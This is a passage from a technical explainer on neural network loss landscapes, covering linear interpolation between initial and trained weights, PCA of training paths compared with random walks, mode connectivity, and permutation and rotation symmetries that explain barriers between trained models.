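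All of these networks fitted their training data well, so the rises weren't a sign that training had gone badly. Lucas and colleagues also found no clear relation between the shape of the line and generalization. Changing only the initialization could change the shape. Among ResNets with batch normalization trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent, the loss rose for 14 of 26 with the usual initialization and for none of 26 when each block of layers initially passed its input through unchanged.

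They then drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points other than the one it was trained from. For a digit classifier and a ResNet-20, the loss changed along these lines in the same way as along the line from the real starting point. The curve therefore can't be a record of what happened during one training run.

Smooth lines have a simpler explanation. When the weights of a linear model move in a straight line, so do its outputs, and a convex loss falls all the way along a line to its minimum. More generally, Lucas and colleagues proved that squared error falls throughout if the path of the outputs ends at the right answer and turns less than 90 degrees in total. In practice, they found that the loss was more likely to rise when the outputs' path bent more and when the weights ended farther from where they began.

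### A plateau that comes from multiplication

The long flat stretch on many lines also has a mundane explanation, according to *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a network has *r* layers, starts with weights close to zero, and adds a learned bias to each class's score in its last layer. At a fraction *a* of the way along the line, each layer's weights are about *a* times their final size. Because the layers multiply together, the part of the output that depends on the image is only *a*ʳ times its final size, while the biases are *a* times their final size.

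If one class has a larger bias than the others, the network assigns every image to that class until the image-dependent part of its output exceeds the gap between the biases. Let S be the final size of that part for the right class, Δ the final gap, and r the number of layers. The two are equal at the fraction a of the way along the line where aʳS = aΔ, so a = (Δ/S)^(1/(r−1)). If Δ is a tenth of S, the network assigns every image to the same class until 46% of the way along the line with four layers, and until 77% with ten.

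Such gaps can appear even when every class has the same number of examples. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the class the network learns last gets the largest bias. Small experiments on digits gave the same result.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation on a ten-layer network trained on MNIST and on VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The plateau in the error rate was much shorter in networks without biases. It was also much shorter in networks with biases when they changed the path between the same two endpoints, scaling the biases of layer h by aʰ instead of a. Neither change had much effect on the plateau in the loss, which grew longer with more layers and smaller initial weights, as one would expect if the multiplied signal is tiny along most of the path.

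They also constructed two functions for which the shape of the curve along a line doesn't reflect how hard the function is to minimize. Minimizing the first is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large cases. Yet from a suitable starting point, the function decreases along a smooth, convex curve on the straight line to its minimum. The hard part is finding the direction of that line, which must already be known before the line can be drawn.

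The second function has a ring-shaped valley whose floor slopes down to a single lowest point. Along a straight line to that point from near the opposite side of the ring, the function rises from about −0.67 to 0 in the middle and then falls to −1.33. Gradient descent can still reach the lowest point by following the valley around the ring.

### Whether the line predicts accuracy

The line could still be useful if its shape showed how good the trained network is. Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested this in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, mainly on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. They varied the initialization, data, training settings and depth, usually with ten runs per version, and plotted the test loss along each line. They counted any rise in the loss as a barrier.

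They also moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its final weights, keeping the rest of the network at its final weights. The standard recipe reached a test accuracy of 92.2%. Its line was a plateau with a sudden drop near the end, although some single blocks had barriers. These are some of the results:

| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on ImageNet | No barrier | Better |
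| Starting from the top of a barrier | No barrier | Better |
| Less training data | No barrier, or lower ones for single blocks | Worse |
| Less weight decay | Barrier in some runs, none in others | Worse |
| More weight decay | Plateau | Worse |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau | Better than at other fixed rates |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | No barrier | Worse than at 0.01 |
| Greater depth | Higher barriers for single blocks | Better |
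| No batch normalization | No barrier | Worse |

A line without a barrier goes with higher accuracy in two of these rows and lower accuracy in three. Varying weight decay within a single setting also shows no consistent pattern. Without weight decay, accuracy fell to about 90%, and the line had a barrier in some runs but not in others. With a fifth of the standard amount, the loss fell steadily along the line in every run. The standard amount gave a plateau and the highest accuracy, and larger amounts kept the plateau but lowered the accuracy.

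When the initialization was varied, the loss along the line matched accuracy in only some experiments. Pre-training on ImageNet removed the plateau and improved accuracy, while pre-training on random labels, without weight decay, raised the barrier and reduced accuracy. But when Vlaar and Frankle reset one block of a trained or pre-trained network to random weights and trained again, accuracy often fell below that of a network trained from scratch. A barrier sometimes appeared on the line, but the barriers didn't track the changes in accuracy.

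In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took runs without weight decay whose lines had a barrier, and trained again from the weights at the barrier's highest point. The loss there was higher than at a random start, but retraining from it raised average accuracy from 90.0% to 91.1%. Points slightly before or after the peak worked about as well. All of these points contain part of a trained network, which may be why they helped.

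Removing barriers could also reduce accuracy. When Vlaar and Frankle lowered the initial learning rate tenfold only for the blocks that had barriers, the barriers disappeared and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.1%. Lowering it only for the rest of the network reduced accuracy by 0.4 points.

The results at fixed learning rates are a counterexample to the idea that moving farther causes barriers. At a rate of 0.1, the weights moved 1.03 times the length of the initial weight vector, and the loss fell steadily along the line. At 0.01, they moved less, 0.88 times that length, but the loss did not fall steadily. Vlaar and Frankle list this second line as a plateau in their table but call it a barrier in their text, so any rise in loss was probably small.

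They conclude that the shape of the line does not reliably indicate test accuracy. The evidence for this is strong for image classifiers like theirs, but it is weaker as a reply to Goodfellow and colleagues, whose claim was about how easy networks are to optimize. A network with less training data is easier to fit but does worse on new images, so we would expect its line to have no barriers if Goodfellow and colleagues are right. Better evidence against their claim comes from the networks of Lucas and colleagues, which trained well despite rises along the line, and from the two functions of Wang and colleagues.

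The running averages stored for batch normalization also affect these curves. Vlaar and Frankle found that these averages seemed to determine most of the curve's shape for a whole block of ResNet-18. Lucas and colleagues recomputed the averages from the training data at every point on the line.

### Plotting the route that training took

A straight line doesn't show the route training took from one end to the other. To show that route, researchers save the weights at intervals during training and project them onto a plane, where each saved network appears as a dot at the point nearest to it. A random plane is almost useless for this, since for ResNet-56 it would capture on average about 0.0002% of the squared distance travelled.

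Li and colleagues showed that random axes can misrepresent the path the weights take during training. In a random plane, the path seemed to wander aimlessly, and it was visible only on greatly magnified axes. The path looked straight when they paired one random axis with the direction from the initial to the final weights, because the random axis captured almost none of its sideways movement.

They recommended principal component analysis, or PCA, which picks the plane that captures as much of the path as possible. It works as follows:

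1. Save the weights θᵢ after each pass through the data, ending with θₙ.
2. Make a matrix M whose rows are the differences θᵢ − θₙ.
3. Take as the first axis the unit vector v that makes the sum of the squared projections, ‖Mv‖², as large as possible.
4. Take as the second axis the unit vector that does the same among directions perpendicular to the first.

The share of the variation that the plane captures is the sum of the squared projections on both axes divided by the total squared length of the rows. Li and colleagues found that this share was between 40% and 90% for VGG-9 trained with small and large batches, with and without weight decay. They concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional, and saw this as consistent with wide, nearly convex regions around the solutions.

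Their plots also show the path crossing the loss contours at right angles early in training, as a path straight downhill would. With small batches and weight decay, the path later circled the solution until a cut in the learning rate let it drop towards a minimum.

Such a plot is easy to misread because the contours show the loss in the plane, and the saved networks mostly lie outside it. If the plane captures 40% of the variation, the other 60% is perpendicular to it. A saved network's loss can therefore be very different from the loss plotted at its dot.

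### A random walk looks low-dimensional too

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what the same method would show for a path with no destination. In a random walk, every step is an independent random draw with an average of zero. They proved that, for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the kth principal component holds this share of the variance:

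ρₖ = 6/(π²k²)

The first principal component of a random walk explains 61% of its variance and the second 15%, so a plane captures 76% of the variance even though the walk has no preferred direction. This is because positions close together in time share most of their steps. The position therefore varies slowly compared with the individual steps, and a few slowly varying components account for most of the variance.

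The projected walk looks directed, although its steps are random. At step t of n, its position on the kth axis is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves.

The first two components of a random walk hold 76% of the variance under standard PCA, which subtracts the average position first. That is inside the 40% to 90% range that Li and colleagues reported. The matrix M contains positions relative to the end of the path instead, and if the software doesn't then subtract the average, the first component holds 81% and the first two hold 90%. A share of 90% may therefore need no special explanation. A share of 40% means the path is less concentrated than a random walk, which can happen when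 a walk stays near a minimum, because the pull back towards the minimum spreads the variance over more components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps and compared the variance of the training path's principal components with their formula for a random walk. The later components matched the formula well, but the first had a larger share of the variance than predicted, especially near the end of training. This excess is evidence that the weights kept drifting in a consistent direction as well as moving randomly.

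More recent papers have used random walks as a baseline. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studied grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The first component held 68% to 83% of the variance in the attention weights, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the baseline. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) followed an optimizer as it compressed text into a few vectors, without changing the model's weights. For models with up to 1.7 billion weights, it found that a random walk could account for much of the path's apparent simplicity.

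*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) describes a transformer's training path as "overwhelmingly one-dimensional", based on 51 saved sets of weights. It measures from the initial weights and doesn't subtract the average, to keep the overall drift. With this method, a random walk would already have about 81% of its variation in the first component, so only a share well above that would be evidence of a preferred direction.

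PCA can also make the loss surface look flatter than it is. In a bowl that is steeper in some directions than others, a noisy path wanders farthest in the flattest directions, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that these directions dominate the principal components after enough steps. A plot of the loss along these components late in training may therefore leave out the steepest directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues had run into a related problem in 2014. They plotted how far the weights had moved along the line from their initial to their final values against their distance from that line. In high dimensions, random walks produced the same smooth arc as real training, so they advised readers to ignore the shape and look at how far the weights got from the line.

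### Planes found by search

PCA chooses a plane to fit a path. Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, went further and trained a plane to show a picture of their choice. They shrank a black-and-white image to about 50 by 50 cells and described the plane by three weight vectors, one for a corner and two for the axes. Each cell then stood for one complete network:

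w(α, β) = w₀ + α·w_right + β·w_up

The optimizer adjusted the three vectors to lower the loss in the black cells and raise it in the white ones. Skorokhodov and Burtsev counted the loss in white cells only up to 2.5, because otherwise the optimizer could score well by making the loss huge everywhere. They kept the two axes perpendicular and equally long.

Every pattern of reasonable size that they tried turned up in the loss surface of a small image classifier, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the pictures looked almost the same for training and test images. The published description implies that the classifier has roughly 150,000 weights, so the optimizer could adjust about 450,000 numbers to match 2,500 black-or-white values.

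In *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (2019), Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues proved that, for any dataset and any smooth pattern, a large enough network has a plane in its weight space where the loss forms that pattern. Their construction sets all the weights in the first layer to zero, so the network ignores its input. Two biases in that layer, h₁ and h₂, are the plane's coordinates. The remaining layers can approximate any smooth function of two numbers, so they can learn to output whatever produces the desired loss at each point.

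For example, suppose half of the correct answers are 0 and half are 1, and the network gives the same output p for every input. Its average squared error is p² − p + ½. The later layers output 0.8 at points where the loss should be 0.34, and 0.5 where it should be 0.25. Varying p with h₁ and h₂ in this way produces the whole picture. The picture is the same on test data with the same mix of answers, because the loss doesn't depend on the inputs.

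Every network in that plane is useless, but Czarnecki and colleagues proved a second result in which the other units of the first layer still receive the input. If the network is again large enough, the plane can show any chosen pattern and also contain a network whose loss is as close as one likes to the lowest possible. A good network at the centre of a picture therefore doesn't guarantee that the picture reflects how that network handles its inputs.

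For the same reason, they warn against training a network to have a particular shape of loss along a few directions. The network might acquire that shape without changing how it processes its inputs.

Skorokhodov and Burtsev took their pictures as evidence that the loss surface is complicated and hard to optimize. That inference has the same weakness as the opposite one Goodfellow and colleagues drew from smooth lines. The planes containing the pictures exist, but ordinary training may never go near them. Skorokhodov and Burtsev also found that random patterns of 30 by 30 cells were much harder to fit with batch normalization, and concluded that batch normalization makes the surface smoother. Difficulty fitting a pattern is weaker evidence than a successful fit, because a different search might have succeeded.

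A striking picture of a large network's loss is therefore weak evidence about the network unless you know how its maker chose the plane. Someone can get an unusual plane by deliberate training, but also by drawing many random planes and publishing the most striking one. If a feature appears in one in 20 random planes, drawing 20 gives a 64% chance of finding it at least once.

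## Low-loss paths between trained models

A deliberately chosen plane is a poor guide to the rest of weight space, but it can show that something exists. In 2018, two groups used such planes and paths to overturn a common interpretation of the loss along the straight line between two trained networks.

If the same architecture is trained twice from different random weights, the loss along the straight line between the two trained networks usually rises, often to the level of random guessing, and then falls again. Im and colleagues saw this rise between every pair of endpoints. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found other paths between trained networks along which the loss stays low. The existence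 of such a path is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss.

### Bending the line

Garipov and colleagues joined two trained networks, θ and θ′, with a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ + 2t(1 − t)·c + t²·θ′

The curve starts at θ when t = 0 and ends at θ′ when t = 1. The control point c is a third complete setting of the weights, which pulls the curve towards itself. If c is the midpoint between the two networks, the curve is just the straight line. The method keeps both ends fixed and trains only c, to make the average loss along the curve, ∫L(φ(t))dt from 0 to 1, as low as possible:

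1. Start with some c, such as the midpoint.
2. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
3. Run that network on a batch of training examples and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights.
4. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), the weight of c in φ(t), and move c a small step downhill.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average loss stops falling.

One pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. Networks with batch normalization need an extra pass at each plotted point to recompute the stored averages.

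In the two-weight model, the loss rises to 0.32 along the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2). A curve with just one control point, c = (0.75, 0.75), connects the same two points without the loss exceeding 0.0003.

A low average could still hide a narrow spike, so Garipov and colleagues evaluated each finished curve at 121 points. These are the worst values they found for five pairs of image classifiers. The loss includes the weight-decay penalty, and "ends" means the worse of the two trained networks:

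| Network and data | Training loss: ends | Straight line | Curve | Test error: ends | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.57 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
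| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Along the straight line, performance fell to the level of random guessing for both VGG-16 pairs. Along the curve, their training loss never rose above its value at the ends. The method also worked for a pair of recurrent networks trained to predict the next word. Their test perplexity was about 79 at the ends, 616 at the worst point of the straight line and 84 at the worst point of the curve.

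Garipov and colleagues also tried a path of two straight pieces with one trained bend, which did about as well except on the Wide ResNet. That exception shows that low training loss along a path does not guarantee low test error. The training loss never exceeded 0.037, but the test error reached 10.4% at one point, more than double its value at the ends.

It also matters that these paths keep the loss low and not just the accuracy high. In an n-layer ReLU network without batch normalization, multiplying the weights of every layer by a number t between 0 and 1, and the biases of layer i by tⁱ, multiplies every output score by tⁿ, so the predicted labels stay the same. A path can therefore shrink the first network to zero and then grow the second one from there, with good accuracy everywhere except at zero. Garipov and colleagues call such paths trivial. The loss along them rises substantially,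 because the shrunken networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes.

### A chain of networks

Draxler and colleagues borrowed a method chemists use to find how molecules change from one stable shape to another. It starts with a chain of networks spaced evenly along the straight line between two trained models. At every step, each network moves to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the path, since otherwise it would slide back to one of the ends. The method then evens out the spacing and adds networks wherever the loss between two neighbours rises too high.

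They trained ten networks of each architecture. On CIFAR-10, the average training loss of ResNet-20 was 0.016 at the ends of the paths and 0.032 at their highest points. For a 40-layer DenseNet, the loss rose from 0.0008 to 0.0046, and the test error from 5.6% to 6.0%. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task.

"Essentially no barriers" is a fair description of those results when the comparison is with an untrained network. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the loss rose sevenfold along the path, from 0.043 to 0.298. The network's loss had fallen below 0.298 about halfway through ordinary training, so the worst point on the path fits the data about as well as a half-trained network. Even so, the test error rose only from 30.3% to 32.4%.

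Every path found this way gives an upper limit on how high the loss must rise between the two networks it joins. These limits also combine. If a path from A to B never exceeds a loss of 0.03, and one from B to C never exceeds 0.05, then the path from A to C through B never exceeds 0.05. Nine paths that link ten networks therefore give a limit for all 45 pairs. The search can get stuck on a bad path, so Draxler and colleagues used this rule to replace such paths with detours through other networks.

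### Same networks, different planes

Garipov and colleagues plotted the loss of ResNet-164 in three planes that all contain the same two trained networks. The first plane also contains a third trained network, and the three networks lie in separate basins. The other two planes each contain a trained control point or bend instead of a third network, and in both planes a strip of low loss connects the two networks.

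The first plot shows only that no low-loss path joins the networks *within that plane*. Each of the other planes contains such a path, and one is enough to show that the networks do not lie in separate valleys.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), which extends the search for paths to generative and contrastive models, argues that the usual plots miss these regions because the plots are low-dimensional. That is only part of the explanation, because a quadratic Bézier curve lies entirely in the plane through its two ends and its control point. A two-dimensional plot can therefore show such a path, but researchers have to find the right plane first.

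### The height of a barrier

Researchers measure how badly the straight line fails with a number called the barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as

B(θ, θ′) = max over a from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − a)θ + aθ′) − [(1 − a)L(θ) + aL(θ′)] }

The part in square brackets is the height of a straight line drawn on the plot between the losses of the two ends. Suppose the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the largest rise above this line is halfway along, where the loss is 0.9. The interpolated loss there is 0.3, so the barrier is 0.6. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero.

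Some papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead. If the loss rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, this method would give a barrier of 0.1, while the formula above would give zero. Papers compute barriers from error rates as well as losses, so a barrier of 0.5 can mean different things in different papers.

### Copies that share their early training

Some pairs of trained networks are connected by a straight low-loss path, which is a much stronger condition than being connected by a curved one. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of a randomly initialized network, using a different random order of the training images and different random crops and flips for each copy. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies and treated a rise of less than two percentage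 points as no barrier.

Two copies of LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, had a straight low-loss path between them when they started from the same weights and differed only in the order of their training data. For every larger network, the error on the line between two such copies rose to the level of random guessing.

Next, they trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier shrank as the shared stretch of training got longer, and it disappeared surprisingly early:

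| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time left to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, and the barriers hardly changed. They concluded that, from an early point in training, the copies will end up in the same linearly connected region regardless of the order of the data.

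These percentages refer to test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer period of shared training to avoid a barrier, and Inception-v3 had a barrier at every split point tested. The ImageNet result is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

### Shuffled units

When two networks are trained separately from different initial weights, loss might rise along the straight line between them even if they have learned the same thing, because the units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not its output.

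A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of its input x. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and is active for positive inputs, and the second has an incoming weight of −1 and is active for negative inputs. Both have an outgoing weight of 1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. But averaging the weights of the two networks gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. With mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the two original networks have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1, so the barrier between them is 1.

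No curve avoids this problem completely. The first unit's incoming weight has to change sign between the two networks, so it is 0 at some point along the curve. At that point, the second unit can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the network is wrong by 1 on the other and the average loss is at least ½.

A third, unused unit changes this, because its incoming weight can change to −1 while its outgoing weight is still 0. It can then gradually take over the second unit's outgoing weight. The second unit, now unused, can replace the first in the same way, and the first can then replace the third. The loss stays at zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues use a similar example to argue that spare units may be why large networks have low-loss paths between them.

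### The permutation conjecture

The units in a single layer of 512 can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50 at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Two networks trained from different random initializations are unlikely to have matching units in the same order, so the barriers between them could come mostly from mismatched units.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set in which the units of each network can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the line between any two networks. They left out the rescaling of units because ordinary training tends to balance the sizes of the weights, while every ordering of the units is equally likely.

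They proved a version only for randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. For trained networks, their main evidence is indirect. They compared barriers between independently trained networks with barriers between shuffled copies of a single network, for which a perfect reordering certainly exists. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar before and after a computer search for good orderings.

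This comparison also tests the search. Wherever the search left a barrier between shuffled copies, it had missed an ordering that existed, so the same failure on independent networks isn't evidence against the conjecture. It isn't evidence for the conjecture either, because the two kinds of pairs can have equally high barriers for different reasons.

Before any neurons were reordered, the barrier first rose with width and then fell, peaking at about the size at which a network can just fit its training data. The barrier rose quickly with depth. For a network with one hidden layer, it was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18, it was between 0.84 and 0.99 on all four datasets tested. Zhan, Li and Wu's later theoretical study of two-layer ReLU networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that even the barrier left after matching neurons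 doesn't simply fall as the network gets wider.

### Matching the units

Ainsworth and colleagues gave direct evidence by finding good orderings. Their fastest method uses only the weights, and reorders the second network's units to make the dot product between the two weight vectors as large as possible. In the absolute-value example, the dot product is 0 before the swap and 4 after it, so the method would make the swap and remove the barrier.

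In a deep network, reordering the units in one layer changes the best order for the neighbouring layers, and finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard. But the best order for one layer is easy to compute if the others stay fixed, so the method goes through the layers one at a time until nothing improves. This takes seconds to a few minutes. Two slower methods use training data: one pairs units that respond alike, and the other adjusts the order to lower the loss of the averaged network.

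All three methods removed the barrier for simple networks trained on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but only when the network was wider than usual. *BUMP* (2026), a later paper on interpolation, reports that this required 16 to 32 times the baseline width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

The result also depended on the type of normalization. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (*REPAIR*, 2022) noticed from the released code that the successful ResNets used layer normalization, which rescales the signals for each input separately, instead of the usual batch normalization. At eight times the ordinary width, the network halfway between two matched ResNet-20s classified 90.3% of test images correctly with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization.

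Their explanation is that averaging weakens the signal. Matched units in two networks are similar but not identical, with a typical correlation of about 0.4. The average of two equally variable signals with that correlation has (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%, of either signal's variance. If every layer lost 30% of the variance it received, less than 3% would remain after ten layers, and the network's activations would barely differ between inputs. Layer normalization restores the signal's size at each layer, but batch normalization with stored averages does not.

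Jordan and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each unit in the interpolated network so that the mean and standard deviation of its activations lay between those of the matched units in the two endpoint networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the midpoint rose from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% at the endpoints. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from below 1% to 56.5%, still about 20 points below the endpoints. Doubling the width reduced that gap to 13 points.

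The correction changes the weights, so the repaired networks no longer lie on the straight line, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is good evidence that a mismatch in signal size causes much of the barrier, but the low-loss path it shows, found without any training, is curved.

### One basin or many pairs

Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the loss surface often contains nearly a single basin once hidden units can be reordered. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because they mostly match two networks at a time. If networks B and C are each reordered to match A, the loss can be flat along the lines from A to B and from A to C, yet there can still be a barrier between B and C.

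*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls the pairwise claim weak linear connectivity and reserves "strong" for the claim that each network has one ordering that connects it to all the others at once. It argues that earlier evidence supports only the weak claim. In its own tests with three networks, barriers fell as width grew, so the strong claim may hold for very wide networks. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes a middle position, in which some special solutions have low-loss straight paths to all the others, but two ordinary solutions may not have such a path between them.

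Ainsworth and colleagues say the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because nobody can check every ordering. For a small network, they constructed solutions that no reordering connects. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that ordinary training finds, but it shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee connectivity.

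### Transformers

Earlier attempts to match BERT transformers by reordering their units lowered the loss barriers between the models without removing them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, attributed the remaining barriers to the other symmetries that transformers have.

Some of these, such as mixing query and key columns, also distort filter-normalized plots. The one that mattered most here involves the residual stream, the list of numbers for each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. If every matrix that writes to the stream rotates its output and every matrix that reads from it first undoes the rotation, the model computes the same thing. This requires that the normalization steps in between not depend on direction. RMSNorm, a common type, meets this condition because it divides the list by its overall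 size, which rotation doesn't change. Theus and colleagues rewrote layer normalization in terms of RMSNorm so that the same argument applies.

A reordering is a special case of a rotation or reflection, and there are far more rotations to choose from. For a stream of 512 numbers, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable quantities. Theus and colleagues began with a match based on the weights and then trained the rotation and the orderings to lower the loss near the middle of the line. These are the barriers in test loss that remained:

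| Matching method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, book text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Units that respond alike | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Similar weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, reordering only in the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the wider symmetry. Both methods used the training loss, but only the one that could rotate the stream removed the barrier for the vision transformers. The trained rotations differed only slightly from those found by weight matching, and the orderings hardly changed. Small errors in the weight-matching rotations were apparently enough to leave a barrier.

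For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 is a big improvement on 4.35, but it still makes perplexity at the worst point about 1.5 times what one would expect from the ends. The result comes from one pair of six-layer models. It is still the clearest sign that barriers between language models come largely from mismatched coordinates. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), a later study of optimizers and connectivity, similarly summarizes the field as finding that straight paths between raw weights typically have high loss, but that low-loss ones often appear once one accounts for symmetries.

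However, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) points out that linear connectivity doesn't always hold outside computer vision, and derives theoretical cases where it fails.

### Reading a path, or the lack of one

Finding a low-loss path between two trained models proves that such a path exists, unless the loss rises between the tested points. With 121 points on a smooth curve, any rise they missed would have to be very narrow.

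Failing to find a low-loss path proves much less than finding one. Garipov and colleagues recount that an earlier method by Freeman and Bruna struggled to keep test accuracy at even 80% along paths between networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two years later, better searches on other architectures found almost flat paths. Similarly, Ainsworth and colleagues could not find flat lines by matching networks early in training. At about the same time, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reported that fully connected networks already share a valley before any training if their neurons are put in an order found at the end of training.

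Proving that no low-loss path exists requires an argument that covers every path, like the one for the two-unit network. Theory doesn't rule out that some large trained networks have no low-loss path between them. The survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes the early theoretical results on connected low-loss regions as falling short of a general theorem for deep networks.

Connectivity also reveals little about the shape of the low-loss region. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) built multi-dimensional volumes of low loss that join many trained networks, so the region is more than a set of narrow paths. But these are existence results too, and they don't show how steep the loss is in directions outside those volumes.

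A connected set need not be convex or wide. In the two-weight model, the straight line between any two points on the zero-loss curve through (1, 1) leaves the curve, and any step off the curve raises the loss. The curve also passes through (10, 0.1), where the loss is about 50 times as sharp as at (1, 1), so two models on the same zero-loss path can differ greatly in sharpness.

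## Whether models joined by a low-loss path behave alike

Models on the same low-loss path can also behave differently. Researchers find and check such a path with one set of data, and two models can fit that data equally well for different reasons. The difference then appears only on other inputs.

### Two cues and one flat line

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels, and in all its training and test photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Let x₁ be 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let x₂ be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "cow" if the result is positive and "camel" if it is negative. With weights (1, 0) it relies on shape, and with weights (0, 1) it relies on the background. Both versions classify every training and test photograph correctly, but they give opposite outputs for any cow on sand or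 camel on grass.

The straight line between them consists of the weights (1 − a, a). Every classifier on it outputs 1 for a cow on grass and −1 for a camel on sand, so if those are the target values, the squared error is zero along the whole line. For a cow on sand, which is unusual, the output is 1 − 2a. It turns negative halfway along, and the squared error rises from 0 at one end to 4 at the other. So even a straight path with no barrier on ordinary photographs can join models that use different cues.

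### Steady accuracy, changing predictions

Real networks also change their predictions along low-loss paths. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different random initial weights and counted how many test images each pair labelled differently. They compared these classifiers with networks close to a single trained one, which they made by taking random steps in weight space, switching off random units, or sampling from Gaussians fitted to weights from the last part of training.

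Less accurate networks can disagree on more images, so Fort and colleagues calculated how much disagreement to expect at each accuracy. With ten classes, suppose one network is right on 90% of images and another on 85%. They would disagree on about 23% of images if their predictions were unrelated, and on about 6% if the second network's predictions were the first's with some labels changed at random. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed with each other more than the nearby networks disagreed with their starting point, but less than networks with unrelated predictions would.

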